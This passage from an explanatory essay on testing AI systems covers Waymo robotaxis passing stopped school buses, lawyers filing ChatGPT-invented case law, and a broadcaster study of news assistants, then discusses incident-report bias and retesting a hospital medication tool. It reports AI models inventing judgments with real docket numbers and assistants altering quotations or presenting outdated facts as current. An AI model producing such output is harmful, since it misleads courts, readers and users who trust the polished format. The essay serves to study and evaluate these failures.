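On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents had happened after the repair, although Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The dispute also shows why it helps to agree on stopping rules. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo not to drive while school buses were running, and said that Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo did restrict its cars after finding two other faults in 2026. It limited freeway driving because the cars could enter closed construction zones, and it tightened its weather limits because they could drive into standing water. NHTSA published recall notices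 for both faults.

### Law: invented cases

In the American case *Mata v Avianca*, a lawyer had ChatGPT draft a court submission, which he and a colleague filed word for word. The submission attributed nonsensical opinions to real judges and gave those opinions the docket numbers of real but irrelevant cases. The High Court quoted this account in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment about similar filings in England. In one of them, a barrister cited a nonexistent housing case, *El Gendi*, with a citation number that belongs to a case about a charity's business rates.

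The English case is weaker evidence about AI. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the first judge couldn't determine whether AI had produced the five fictitious citations.

A lawyer who misremembers a case might get its name or year wrong, but would hardly make up a whole judgment by accident. People sometimes invent cases deliberately. The High Court mentions a barrister who was jailed for 12 months for having another person put a fake authority before a court, with no AI involved. A language model can produce a fake judgment without any intent to deceive, and the correct format and real number make it look as if someone has checked it.

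Any law firm could have found this problem by asking the model for 50 cases and looking each one up. Lawyers can also check every citation before filing, and the court confirmed that they have a professional duty to do so. But finding a case in a database doesn't prove that it supports the argument, so someone still has to read the case.

### News: outdated facts and altered quotes

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity changed a union leader's words but left them in quotation marks. The assistants refused to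 answer only 17 of a larger set of 3,113 questions.

Someone who hadn't followed the news might also have named Francis, but not after writing down when he died. Readers also expect quotations to be exact, so they see no reason to check an altered one.

A fixed test can't include events that haven't happened yet, but it can cover the type of error they can cause. For example, a tester could ask every week who holds public offices that have just changed occupants. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a similar test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably but sometimes presented outdated information as current.

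It is harder to tell whether assistants are improving. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in six months, but the first round used paid versions of most of the assistants and the second used free ones. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories from foreign states about three-quarters of the time and did better than search engines. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, although the company behind the study graded the answers with its own AI model. These studies used different kinds of questions, so their percentages can't be read as a trend.

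### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can prove that an error is possible, but they rarely show how common it is. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin when CBS News reported on them, and the company pointed out that human drivers there had committed more than 10,000 a year. Neither number is a rate, and to calculate one we'd need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus in Austin. In its statement, Waymo said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country.

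A low overall crash rate doesn't rule out a new kind of fault either. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, even though the company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer.

Many errors also leave no record. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing cars, but the same violation might go unnoticed in a town where buses have no cameras. Media reports, not a routine check, prompted the regulator's first investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The regulator thought earlier incidents were likely because the cars drove two million miles a week.

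Strange errors are more likely to be noticed than ordinary ones, which distorts the picture of what usually goes wrong. Suppose staff report half of the medication tool's absurd errors but only 2% of its plausible ones:

| | Absurd errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool made | 20 | 100 |
| Errors staff reported | 10 | 2 |

Absurd errors make up 83% of the reports but only 17% of the errors. The English court filing may be an example of this imbalance. Besides citing invented cases, it stated that the law "requires" a council to house someone during a review, although the statute says "may". A person could easily make that mistake, and it attracted far less attention than the invented cases.

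### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to the version, instructions and users in the test. Waymo's update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, which caused an older feature to misfire. The hospital's supplier could cause a similar problem if it rewrote the tool's instructions to reduce false alarms, because the tool might then also pass dangerous orders more often. Even an unchanged tool may perform worse if it moves to a ward that uses different abbreviations, or if new pharmacists trust it more than their predecessors did.

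Whether or not a regulator has to approve the change, the hospital should repeat every test whose result could depend on the part that changed. If nobody can say what a change affects, it should repeat them all:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All tests, then a silent trial beside the old version |
| New instructions to the model | All tests except those of the separate program that adds the doses |
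| New entries in the drug database | Orders for the affected products, including the program's totals |
| New cameras or label designs | Label reading, and a new sample to estimate the miss rate |
| New ward or new pharmacists | A miss-rate sample from that ward, and planted errors for those pharmacists |

After any change, the hospital should also rerun every order on which the tool has ever made a dangerous error.

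A full retest needs 2,995 new dangerous orders, which take more than a year and a half to accumulate. A hospital that accepts a new model every few months would therefore have to test it mostly on edited orders. The hospital has good reason to insist on a fixed version and infrequent updates.

The assessor should compare the types of errors as well as their number. Suppose the old and new versions each process the same 1,000 difficult orders (invented results):

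| Type of error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands an abbreviation | 20 | 3 |
| Leaves a second product out of the total | 12 | 9 |
| Misreads the strength | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

The new version makes fewer errors, but it misreads the strength more than twice as often. A chi-square test, a standard way to compare such counts, shows that chance would produce a difference this large in the pattern of errors less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The assessor should also count the orders that only the new version gets wrong. If both versions fail on 10 orders, the new one has fixed 30 errors and introduced 20. Pharmacists who have learned to look for misunderstood abbreviations may not notice a wrong strength, so the hospital should test them by planting some of those 20 errors in their queue before it installs the new version.
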